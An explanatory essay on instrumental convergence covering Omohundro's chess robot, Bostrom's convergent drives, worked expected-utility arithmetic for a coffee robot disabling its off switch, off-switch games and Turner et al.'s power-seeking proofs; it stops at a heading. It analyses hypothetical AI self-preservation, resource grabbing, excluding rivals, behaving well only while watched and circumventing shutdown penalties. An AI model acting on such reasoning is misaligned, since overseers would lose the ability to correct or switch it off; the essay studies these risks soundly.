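# Would advanced AI seek survival, resources and solitude, and must sociality be designed into it?

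## What is meant by a drive, and by being social or solitary

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, above all staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the version that later writers mostly debate. The thesis matters outside philosophy because it contributes to the worry that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control, with no practical way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the likelihood of such a loss of control is uncertain but that it could be extremely severe, and notes that experts disagree about both.

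Whether an AI would seek survival and resources is a separate question from whether it would want company, or even tolerate it. People tend to conflate the two because humans fear death, want more than they have and hate being left alone. But an AI might protect its own existence without caring about anyone, or care a good deal about people and not mind being switched off.

Suppose a laboratory sets up an AI, called the prover, to prove theorems. The prover shares a computing cluster with several other AIs. The laboratory's staff choose the problems, read the proofs, pay for the electricity and can switch off any of the machines.

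### Goals, utility and reward

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. The prover's final goal is proved theorems, and a larger share of the cluster is an instrumental goal. The difference would show if extra processors stopped helping with proofs, because a prover that wanted them only as a means would lose interest in them. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom observes that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival, while an AI could place none on it and still have an instrumental reason to survive.

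A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The prover's might give one point per theorem. A plan's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one plan is certain to yield ten theorems, and another has an even chance of yielding thirty or none. The second plan has an expected utility of fifteen, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that expected utility maximisation is an assumption about how an agent chooses its means. It leaves the agent's ends open, since it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

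A reward function is the rule used in training to score a learning system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), behaviour that earns reward becomes more frequent. For example, the prover's trainers might give it a point whenever a proof checker accepts its output.

A system may not want what its trainers rewarded. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends a version of the inference from reward to goal: if talk of goals merely describes patterns in behaviour, then the reward function seems to fix the final goal of a system that learns by reinforcement. But David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment that is hard to reconcile with this inference. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also picked up the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful,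 it gathered them and ignored the chests. A system trained to prove theorems could similarly end up pursuing short proofs, or the checker's approval, instead of theorems.

Today the laboratory would probably build its prover as a language model agent, which is a model trained mainly on text that is given tools and can take a series of actions. In Tarsney's description, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the results. It is unclear where such a system's final goal is located. It could be in the user's instruction or in dispositions left over from training, and some writers doubt that there is one. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that a language model can at best form goals subordinate to the one its user supplies. Reasoning about what an agent's goals imply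 applies only to the extent that the system behaves like something with goals.

### Two things called a drive

Omohundro used "drives" for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He meant conclusions that a capable agent would reach by working out what its goal requires. Bostrom thinks the word misleads because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists through willpower. He notes that most adults have good reason to file a tax return, since not filing causes trouble that interferes with their other aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file one.

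Hunger and thirst are drives in the other sense. Heylighen gives the example of a thirsty animal, which will travel far to find a water hole, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Natural selection removed the animals that failed to look after themselves and left the survivors with internal signals of danger and benefit. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The animal does this without reasoning, and the same mechanism will occasionally make it eat a sweet fruit that is poisonous.

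A reasoned drive should lapse when the reason for it no longer holds. If the prover learns that an exact copy will take over its files tonight and prove the same theorems, most of its reason to keep running disappears. Bostrom accepts that, for software that can duplicate itself, the survival of a particular copy need not matter much as long as something with the same goals carries on. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, is less sure. He suggests that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Even then, the copy would be preserving itself for the sake of the theorems, whereas an animal's fear of death would not be eased by having a twin.

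The difference also affects what counts as evidence. Heylighen remarks that if the power failed, an AI would stop without trying to restore the supply. This is a reasonable observation about hunger-like drives in present systems, but it doesn't apply to the reasoned kind, which needs only a goal and some grasp of what the goal depends on. He argues separately against the reasoned kind that the possibilities in any realistic situation multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate a full utility function over them. This is a fair objection to perfect maximisers but a much weaker one to rough planners, because the prover does not have to score every possible future to infer that it can't finish a proof while switched off.

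### Being social, and two ways of being solitary

Suppose the prover passes a useful lemma to another AI in the laboratory. If it does so only because that AI will pass lemmas back, this is strategic cooperation, which means working with others only because it serves some other goal. If it does so because it cares how the other AI gets on, or about working alongside it, it has a social motive, which means caring about other agents, or about being with them, as a final goal. An agent can care about others without wanting their company, or the reverse. A recluse who leaves her money to a hospital cares about people without wanting them around, and many performers want an audience without caring much who is in it. Social motives are not always gentle. Those Bostrom would expect in an intelligent social species include in-group loyalty and resentment of free-riders.

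An observer ordinarily could not tell a strategic prover from a social one, because their behavior differs only when cooperation stops being useful to them. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and which treats people well because this helps it calculate more of them. Once it expects to calculate more by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". This is a thought experiment about an agent with a single final goal, not evidence about any existing system, but the same logic applies when the stakes are small. A prover that shares lemmas only to get others in return stops sharing when the other AI has none left to give.

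The distinction between strategic and social can become less clear over time. An agent that others can't trust misses out on deals, so, as Bostrom points out, it may have a strategic reason to make promise-keeping one of its *final* goals and to let others verify that it has. It would then keep even promises that put it at a disadvantage. Similarly, he notes, people who decide to have a child may not care much about the future child beforehand, yet expect to come to value it for its own sake.

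Solitude has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense is indifference to company, which means having no motive to be with others or to be alone. An indifferent prover keeps working whether or not anyone else is in the laboratory. The strong sense is exclusion of rivals, which means removing or avoiding other agents because they threaten one's goals. A prover excludes rivals, even if it dislikes nobody, when it locks other AIs out of the cluster, or disables its off switch and bars the door to people who might repair the switch. Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility function counts only games won. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping him becomes a subgoal, because the utility function assigns no penalty to murder.

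The same agent can show both indifference and exclusion, because indifference describes what it wants and exclusion describes what it does. A theorem prover with no social motive would trade with an AI that has lemmas to offer, ignore one that has nothing, and shut out one that uses up the computing cluster. Omohundro lists the ways to get other agents' resources as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and in his account an agent chooses trade by the same calculation as the rest. Carried far enough, exclusion would produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, in this case a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals that can settle global policy by itself. A singleton could still keep any amount of company that posed no threat, because the definition rules out only rivals.

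### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A prover would therefore not necessarily come to care about its colleagues just by being intelligent enough. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

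The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and so infer a much stronger claim about which agents are likely. Bostrom also made a claim about likelihood in 2012, that an AI with a simple goal, like counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models have made that look doubtful. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both are in the text they learn from, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A good answer in conversation is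 some evidence of moral understanding, but much weaker evidence of what a system would pursue when acting by itself.

Other critics dispute the possibility claim. Müller and Cannon (2022) argue that a superintelligence able to reason about everything else should also be able to ask whether its goals make sense, and so to see that making paperclips endlessly is not worthwhile. Dung replies that it might well be able to do this but would have no motive to change, because any reason to revise its goal must come from the goals it already has, and a paperclip goal normally provides none.

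A second objection, which Dung attributes to Olle Häggström, comes from metaethics. If moral truths exist, if they are knowable, and if sincerely judging that one ought to do something always brings some motivation to do it, then a superintelligence would have moral motivation. Dung answers that the last premise is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine that declared killing wrong and then killed would not count as judging sincerely, but this would not prevent the killing. This seems right, and the thesis still holds as a claim about possibility. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, and gives "a decent chance" that humans and AI would align on moral values if these are real in the way mathematical truths are. The AI would then follow those values whether or not its designers liked them. Even so, a prover that knew its duties to its colleagues and fulfilled them might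 not want their company.

Bostrom pairs the thesis with a warning against reading human motives into machines. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, he writes, but they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. Even a space alien, as a product of evolution, could be expected to care about food, injury and perhaps its reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these. The warning applies equally to picturing an AI as lonely and to picturing it as unable to stand people. Heylighen uses it against the pessimists, who in his view wrongly attribute to machines a taste for dominance that natural selection gave to animals. But Bostrom's argument requires only that power and resources be useful, whether or not a machine has that taste.

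### Bostrom's list

If an AI's final goals could be almost anything, predicting what it will do looks hopeless. Bostrom's way round this is to look for instrumental goals that would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He names five:

- Self-preservation. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there. The prover can't finish tomorrow's proof if someone deletes it tonight.
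- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged. If the laboratory retrains the prover to write poetry, the world gets fewer theorems.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning finds more proofs, though an agent with reliable expert advice to hand may not need it.
- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, such as faster proof search on the same processors.
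- Resource acquisition. More processors and energy, or the money to buy them, serve nearly any project.

An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that something would help an agent to claiming that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad (2026) applies the point to survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that an agent's final goals may include respect for human preferences, which can conflict with staying switched on. The question about drives is therefore connected to the question about sociality, since whether the prover would fight for the cluster depends partly on whether it cares about anyone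 else who uses it.

Solitude is not on Bostrom's list of five. Tarsney also mentions information and keeping one's options open, *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the latter to Bostrom's five, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) includes the prevention of counterfeit utility, which roughly means that an agent guards against fooling itself about its own success. None of these additions is a preference for being alone. Bostrom comes closest when he remarks in his conclusions that an agent would often have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, if it could. He also admits that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

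The omission makes sense because being alone does not help with most goals in most situations. The prover's colleagues use processor time, but they also find errors in its proofs and repair the servers. To conclude from Bostrom's list that an AI would exclude rivals, one must also show that they endanger its goal, and that removing them is feasible and would serve the goal better than bargaining with them or leaving them alone. Whether an AI would be indifferent to company is a separate question, which depends on whether its design or training gave it a social motive.

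## How a goal can lead to self-preservation and resource acquisition

The best-known argument that a harmless goal could make a machine protect itself and gather resources is about a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) predicted that, without special precautions, such a robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He explained his reasoning in a workshop talk the same year and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

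### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro defines an intelligent system broadly, as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and engineers can build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or something else. In his example, a robot has the goal of playing chess and can model the effects of its actions. When a roboticist reaches for the plug, the robot can compare a future in which it is off and plays no more chess with one in which it keeps playing. The second scores higher against its goal, so the robot acts to stay on without anyone having to program in a fear of death.

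In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to friends. Adults had been less receptive, and at some of his lectures people stood up, red in the face, and screamed things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to become an expected utility maximiser, the rational agent of economic theory, even if its builders did not make it one. He gives the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off, and a rival could exploit the inconsistency by offering bets that the person accepts and always loses. Omohundro thinks that a machine able to inspect its own design would remove every such inconsistency it had the resources to fix,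 including those that no rival had yet exploited. Bostrom, who discusses inconsistent beliefs rather than preferences, is more cautious. In his view, an agent that never bets, or that expects to meet no one who would exploit it through bets, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Whoever is right, the chess robot has a reason to stay plugged in as long as it prefers more chess to less and understands what the plug does.

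The argument about resources has the same form. Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as the basic resources, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals. For the chess robot, extra processors and the electricity to run them would allow a deeper search for good moves, and a longer working life would allow more games. Omohundro also imagines the robot wanting money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and robbing banks to get it. He adds that it would want resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

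The robot's behaviour depends a good deal on what it counts. If engineers define its goal as the largest possible number in the register where it records its wins, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rats that refused food and kept pressing a button wired to their pleasure centres. He thinks a goal about what happens in the world avoids the problem. Even a robot that gave up chess to increase the number could still resist being switched off, because it can't add to the number once it is off.

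### What the robot lacks

Omohundro says in the talk that the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In 2013 he added "paranoid" to the comparison, after describing how the robot would also guard against intrusion, deception and manipulation.

The comparison is about what the robot's utility function leaves out. The function counts only chess, so an injured bystander does not change the total. Suppose the robot can reach a power socket by two routes, one of which involves knocking somebody down the stairs. If both routes lead to the same amount of chess, the robot has no preference between them. If the harmful route saves it a second of playing time, it takes that route. It does not enjoy the harm or hold a grudge against the person, and it has no reason to hurt people when doing so would gain it no chess. The robot has no social motives, and its self-preservation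 and resource acquisition are dangerous because nothing in its goal counts against them.

Even without social motives, the robot might not seek solitude. In Omohundro's 2013 version, its goal is to win as many games as possible against *good players*, which would give it a reason to keep such players alive and willing to play, at least until it could build its own opponents. This cooperation would be strategic, not a sign of friendship.

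Omohundro cites an estimate that sociopaths make up 4% of the human population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. He says that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm, and he recommends something similar for machines, along with prosocial terms in their utility functions. Enforcement would deter the chess robot only if punishment interfered with its chess. A robot that expected to be locked up for ten years for robbing a bank might well not rob it, so the argument depends partly on the penalties the robot expects.

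### Bostrom's version and its premises

Bostrom expects self-preservation because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, and this reasoning does not depend on the robot example. He qualifies his conclusion, saying that agents would care about their own survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

This reason affects what an agent does only if its goal concerns later outcomes. Shutting down a robot whose goal is to win games over the coming years would stop it from winning them, while a program whose only goal is to choose the best move in the current position can be shut down after moving without affecting that goal.

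The agent also needs foresight. The short entry *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* says that it must have enough "big-picture awareness" to see that its goal won't be achieved if it is turned off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, argues that a chess program could never make this connection. On this view, the program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions that its programmers defined, so it makes no sense to suppose that more computing power would lead it to strategies in the outside world.

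This objection is correct for ordinary chess engines. More computing power lets them look further ahead in the game, but they still consider only chess positions. Omohundro, however, assumes a robot that reasons about its own hardware and the people near it, and the post itself anticipates the reply that some algorithms could have a wider search space. The objection therefore limits which systems the argument covers. It is a good reason to doubt Omohundro's remark in the talk that his claims hold for "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", unless being powerful includes having a model of the world that contains the off switch.

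The agent must also have some means of protecting itself. A program that can only output chess moves may understand its situation perfectly and still be unable to stop someone from unplugging it, while a robot with arms could keep people away from the plug. *The shutdown problem* says that software without a body might copy itself to new servers, make promises or threats, or block people's access to its power source. Bostrom warns against assuming that people can list all the options in advance, since a very intelligent agent might think of some that they have missed.

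Finally, survival or additional resources must be worth the effort of securing them. Bostrom discusses this condition mainly in connection with resources. Acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather raw materials easily or turn them into something useful. The same can be true of an agent that arrives after its competitors have taken what was within reach.

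Bostrom expects resources in space to become much easier to acquire as technology matures. An agent that can build a self-replicating spacecraft would need to launch only one, and the copies could spread through the uninhabited universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to harvest resources everywhere else. It could use them to compute better ways of running the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. Bostrom is describing an agent that has no serious rivals and uses technology that does not currently exist.

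Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire resources even without a competitive social world around it, because resources are useful for physical projects. He grants that much human accumulation serves social purposes, such as status, mates, friends and influence, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a machine without those purposes would stop once it had enough computing power to run its own mind. This seems right, but it shows only that one motive for accumulation would remain, not how strong that motive would be. Thorstad similarly objects that the general argument leaves open how *much* power an agent would pursue.

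### Fetching the coffee, with numbers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of fetching coffee instead of chess. On one of his lecture slides, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't do that if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch.

Suppose the robot assigns a utility of 1 to delivering a cup of coffee and 0 to not delivering one. There is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it always succeeds. Before setting out, it can disable the switch, but doing so reduces its utility by *c*. The reduction might reflect the time this takes or wear on the robot's parts, as long as its utility function counts them.

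If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it disables the switch, it is certain to get the coffee but loses *c* in utility, so its expected utility is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is therefore better when *c* is below 0.05, and the robot has no preference when *c* is exactly 0.05. For example, disabling gives an expected utility of 0.98 when *c* is 0.02, so the robot disables the switch, but only 0.90 when *c* is 0.10, so it leaves the switch alone.

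More generally, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *V* is what the robot would lose by it, the robot disables the switch when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*.

Russell made a stronger claim in an online debate with Yann LeCun and others, which the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. He imagines an agent whose only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the human. He says the agent will necessarily press the button, however small the chance that the human will act. This is correct for his example because pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so *c* is zero and any positive *p* is enough. But if pressing the button reduced the reward by even 0.001, the agent would ignore any risk of shutdown smaller than one in a thousand. Russell's example shows that self-preservation needs no emotion or instinct, but whether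 a particular agent would act to preserve itself depends on *p* and *c*.

The calculation also assumes that disabling the switch is sure to work. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that someone will notice the attempt and permanently stop the robot. Trying then has an expected utility of at most 0.90, which is worse than 0.95 even if the attempt itself uses no time or resources. The robot would therefore leave its switch alone, although a more skilful robot with the same goal might not. A robot that behaves well under supervision may still have reason to misbehave later.

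Another robot might also be able to deliver the coffee. If the first robot's goal is for the coffee to arrive, whoever brings it, and the second robot would succeed 80% of the time, shutting down the first reduces the expected delivery by only 0.2 of a cup. The most the first robot would give up to disable the switch then falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If its goal is to deliver the coffee itself, the second robot makes no difference and the limit stays at 0.05.

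The same formula applies to resources. Suppose nobody is going to switch the robot off, but its battery has a 2% chance of failing on the way. A spare with the same failure rate cuts the risk of having no working battery to 0.04%, so it is worth just under 0.02 of a cup of coffee. A third battery is worth about 0.0004 of a cup. The robot has a reason to acquire more than it was given, but the reason weakens very quickly because one cup of coffee is a small job. The chess robot's reason weakens more slowly because there is always another game to play.

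### Deadlines

A shorter-term goal can weaken or remove the robot's reason to disable its off switch. Suppose its only goal is to have the coffee delivered within one minute. If the original 5% risk was spread evenly over an hour's errand, the risk in any one minute is about 0.0009, so removing it is worth at most that much to the robot. If disabling the switch takes two minutes, the robot has no reason to try, and it has no reason to stay on once the minute is over.

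A deadline does not entirely remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* points out that any goal that takes time is, by definition, set back if the agent shuts down too soon. A deadline even gives the agent more reason to resist a brief interruption. A robot with no deadline that is switched off at noon and restarted at one o'clock still delivers the coffee, but if it had a one-minute limit, the same pause would make it fail. Short tasks are safer mainly because they leave little time for anything to go wrong and little time for the agent to respond.

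A deadline is also different from impatience. Bostrom argues that an agent that cares less and less about the distant future would still keep gathering resources. If it discounts what it would gain from launching a spacecraft a hundred million years from now, it also discounts the resources it would use for the launch. Both discounts grow together, so the launch remains worthwhile.

### When enough is not quite enough

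A robot with a limited goal, such as delivering one cup of coffee, can still gain from being more certain that it has delivered the cup. Such a goal seems safer than playing as much chess as possible, because the robot gains nothing from a second cup and so has no reason to acquire resources for making more.

Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might have miscounted, or one of them might not meet the specification, so it can use spare resources to check. Each check reduces its doubt by less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better option, it will keep checking and keep acquiring the resources to do so.

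A fixed penalty for each check eventually stops the agent from checking, though a very small penalty allows many checks first. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of success, success is worth 1, and each check finds and repairs half of any remaining faults. Successive checks are then worth 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125, 0.000625 and so on. These values never reach zero, so without a penalty the agent never stops. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, it stops after three, because the fourth is worth less than the penalty.

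An agent has a reason to limit its resource use only if using more would count against its own goal. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no reason to avoid using up a town's electricity unless doing so would leave it with fewer paperclips. Designers could build in a reason, for example by subtracting from the agent's score for every unit of energy it uses. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* mentions an extreme case, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and notes that such a goal would limit the AI's growth. If the goal covered only the AI's own consumption, it might switch itself off, but if the goal covered everyone's consumption, the AI would have a reason to interfere with everyone else.

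Designers could also ask for a 95% chance of coffee instead of the best possible chance. Leaving the switch alone gives the robot exactly 95%, so the robot no longer needs to disable the switch. But disabling it also meets the target, and the goal gives the robot no reason to prefer either plan. Its choice will depend on something else in its design, perhaps a habit of taking the first acceptable plan it finds. A penalty for disabling the switch does more than the 95% target, because it gives the robot a reason to leave the switch working.

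### A penalty for interfering

The most direct such disincentive is a penalty. Suppose the designers subtract 0.2 from the robot's utility if it tampers with its switch. Disabling the switch then gives it at most 0.8, compared with 0.95 for leaving it alone, so the robot doesn't disable it. This is a small example of Thorstad's point that staying switched on can conflict with an agent's other final goals.

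The penalty has to outweigh what is at stake. A robot that wants to play chess indefinitely, and expects to play another million games, would lose 50,000 games on average from a 5% risk of shutdown. A penalty equivalent to a thousand games would not deter it from removing that risk. If the robot keeps finding ways to play more games, any fixed penalty will eventually be too small.

The penalty must also cover everything the designers would object to. A robot that loses points for touching the switch can still lock the door to the room where the switch is. In his talk, Omohundro considered a similar proposal for stopping machines from modifying themselves, which was to give them a kind of "revulsion" at the idea. He thought a machine would look for a way around the revulsion, for example by building a second machine to do what the revulsion prevented it from doing. This is a strong objection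 to penalties for particular actions. It is weaker against a penalty for the *result*, such as people losing the ability to switch the machine off by whatever route, but designers would then have to define that result and the machine would have to be able to recognise it.

Another approach is to compensate the robot for being switched off. Suppose it gets 1 for delivering the coffee and also 1 if somebody switches it off. It then expects 1 whether or not it disables the switch, so even a slight disadvantage to disabling it is enough to deter the robot. But the robot also has no reason to prefer fetching the coffee to switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar problem in earlier work by Nate Soares and others, where adjusting the utility function at best left a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and pressing it.

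### A goal of being shut down

Some goals favor shutdown over self-preservation. A machine whose goal is to be off has no instrumental reason to stay on, except to arrange its own shutdown. Omohundro calls such goals "perverse" and thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from earlier research that receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

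Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown a machine's primary goal, as a safeguard in case the machine turns out to be more capable than its makers expected. Designers would put the off switch out of easy reach. To get useful work from the machine, they would also give it a secondary objective, or promise to switch it off once it had done a reasonable job. The machine would then do best by working unless it was powerful enough to reach the switch, in which case it would turn itself off and leave nobody worse off than before.

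Conitzer also points out that this could go badly. The machine might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it had really succeeded, which is the paperclip-maker's problem with higher stakes. A machine that couldn't reach its switch might behave badly on purpose so that somebody would press it. The proposal therefore removes the motive for self-preservation but not the motive to gain power over other things.

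A learning system might not end up wanting what its designers intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that people want to shut down, but that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. If reaching shutdown is worth 1 to the agent and each step towards the switch is worth 0.1, it could collect more than 1 by stepping back and forth until it had taken eleven forward steps. It could keep collecting value this way for as long as it stayed on, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

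### A robot that is unsure what people want

In the coffee calculation, shutdown was a random event with a 5% chance of happening, and it gave the robot no information. But a person who reaches for the switch may know something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this possibility as a small mathematical game. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

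Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to the coffee being worth 1 to her, and a 10% chance to it being worth −2, perhaps because she is trying to sleep. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for her decision, and she always decides correctly, she stops it only when the coffee would be bad for her, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch working so that she can correct its mistakes, and it has no reason to press the switch itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs that give some chance to both possibilities, provided that the human chooses rationally.

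By the definition used so far, this robot has a social motive, since the human's good is its final goal, but that isn't enough to make it leave its switch alone. Suppose she makes the wrong decision some fraction *e* of the time, whether or not the coffee would be good for her. The value of waiting is then 0.9 − 1.1*e*, which drops below 0.7 once she is wrong more than about 18% of the time. Then a robot that cares only about her welfare will disable its switch. If it were certain that she wanted the coffee, it would do so at any error rate above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion in a different model, where a robot with an imperfectly rational human leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then may not.

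Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer to people. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a very capable machine, even a well-intentioned one, might come to see most adults as equally unfit to switch it off.

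## What the proofs show about an agent with randomly chosen goals

Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about nearly all goals. A few examples chosen to illustrate it, such as the chess robot and the coffee robot, can't establish it, so several researchers have turned to mathematics. Most of them assume the agent's goal is unknown, treat it as a random draw from all the goals it could have, and work out which actions would best serve most of those goals.

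### One way to be off and three ways to be on

Suppose a robot can end up in one of four lasting situations: off, in the kitchen, in the garden or in the garage. A random process draws each situation's reward independently from the same distribution, and the robot chooses the situation with the highest reward. Ignoring ties, each situation is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot avoids shutdown 75% of the time, because three of the four situations leave it on. With *n* lasting situations besides shutdown, it avoids shutdown with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is ninety-nine.

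The robot also has to be patient, because the three rooms give it a reason to stay on only if it cares about what happens later. Suppose the rooms lie beyond a corridor, and the robot cares only about the next place it reaches. It then compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so it accepts shutdown half the time.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and its current state and chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. In these proofs the reward function represents the agent's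 own goal, whereas in training it is only the rule that scores the agent's behaviour.

The general result holds even when rewards aren't drawn independently. Any reward function has a set of versions made by shuffling the same numbers among the states. Whenever one version makes shutdown best, swapping the numbers for shutdown and the kitchen produces another version that makes the kitchen better than shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that the versions favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring avoiding it, provided the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and has at least one other state where it could stay forever. With two or more such states, the versions favouring shutdown are outnumbered for some reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, although very few of them resemble the game's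 normal score.

The exact probability depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the robot could choose between being off in the kitchen, the garden or the garage, and its goal could assign them different values, there would be three ways to be off and three to be on, and the 75% would fall to 50%. A real machine can probably bring about many more outcomes while running than by stopping, but the proof assumes this about the machine's situation and about which differences matter to its goal.

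### What counts as power

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent acting optimally could do from there, averaged across the possible reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in it, and they scale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. For a very patient agent, a state that gives access to two lasting situations has a power of 2/3, the average of the best of two draws, and a state that gives access to three has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

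By this definition, an action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does. This covers a lot of innocent behaviour. For example, a robot that leaves a vase unbroken keeps more options open than one that smashes it, because it can still smash the vase later. The definition also doesn't refer to control over anyone else, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when agents that seek power in this sense would take it away from others.

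Their theorems require a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping states in pairs can turn everything the agent can do after one action into something it can do after the other. The robot's rooms meet this condition, because swapping "off" with "kitchen" turns staying off forever into staying in the kitchen forever. An irregular environment might not. If one door leads to two ordinary rooms and another leads to three rooms with trapdoors that open at random, no swap makes the ordinary rooms match any of the rooms with trapdoors.

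Most goals do not necessarily favour the more powerful option. Turner and colleagues constructed a small environment in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second route is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other does and more, but going there is a detour for most goals. The theorems are therefore most reliable for irreversible actions, such as shutdown, and less informative about whether an agent would go out of its way to collect resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

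The definition also measures an agent's power by what an optimal policy could achieve. By this standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues mention this problem and offer a variant that counts only the policies an agent can find. They also stress that real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see their whole environment. They add that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

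### Agents that fall short of optimal

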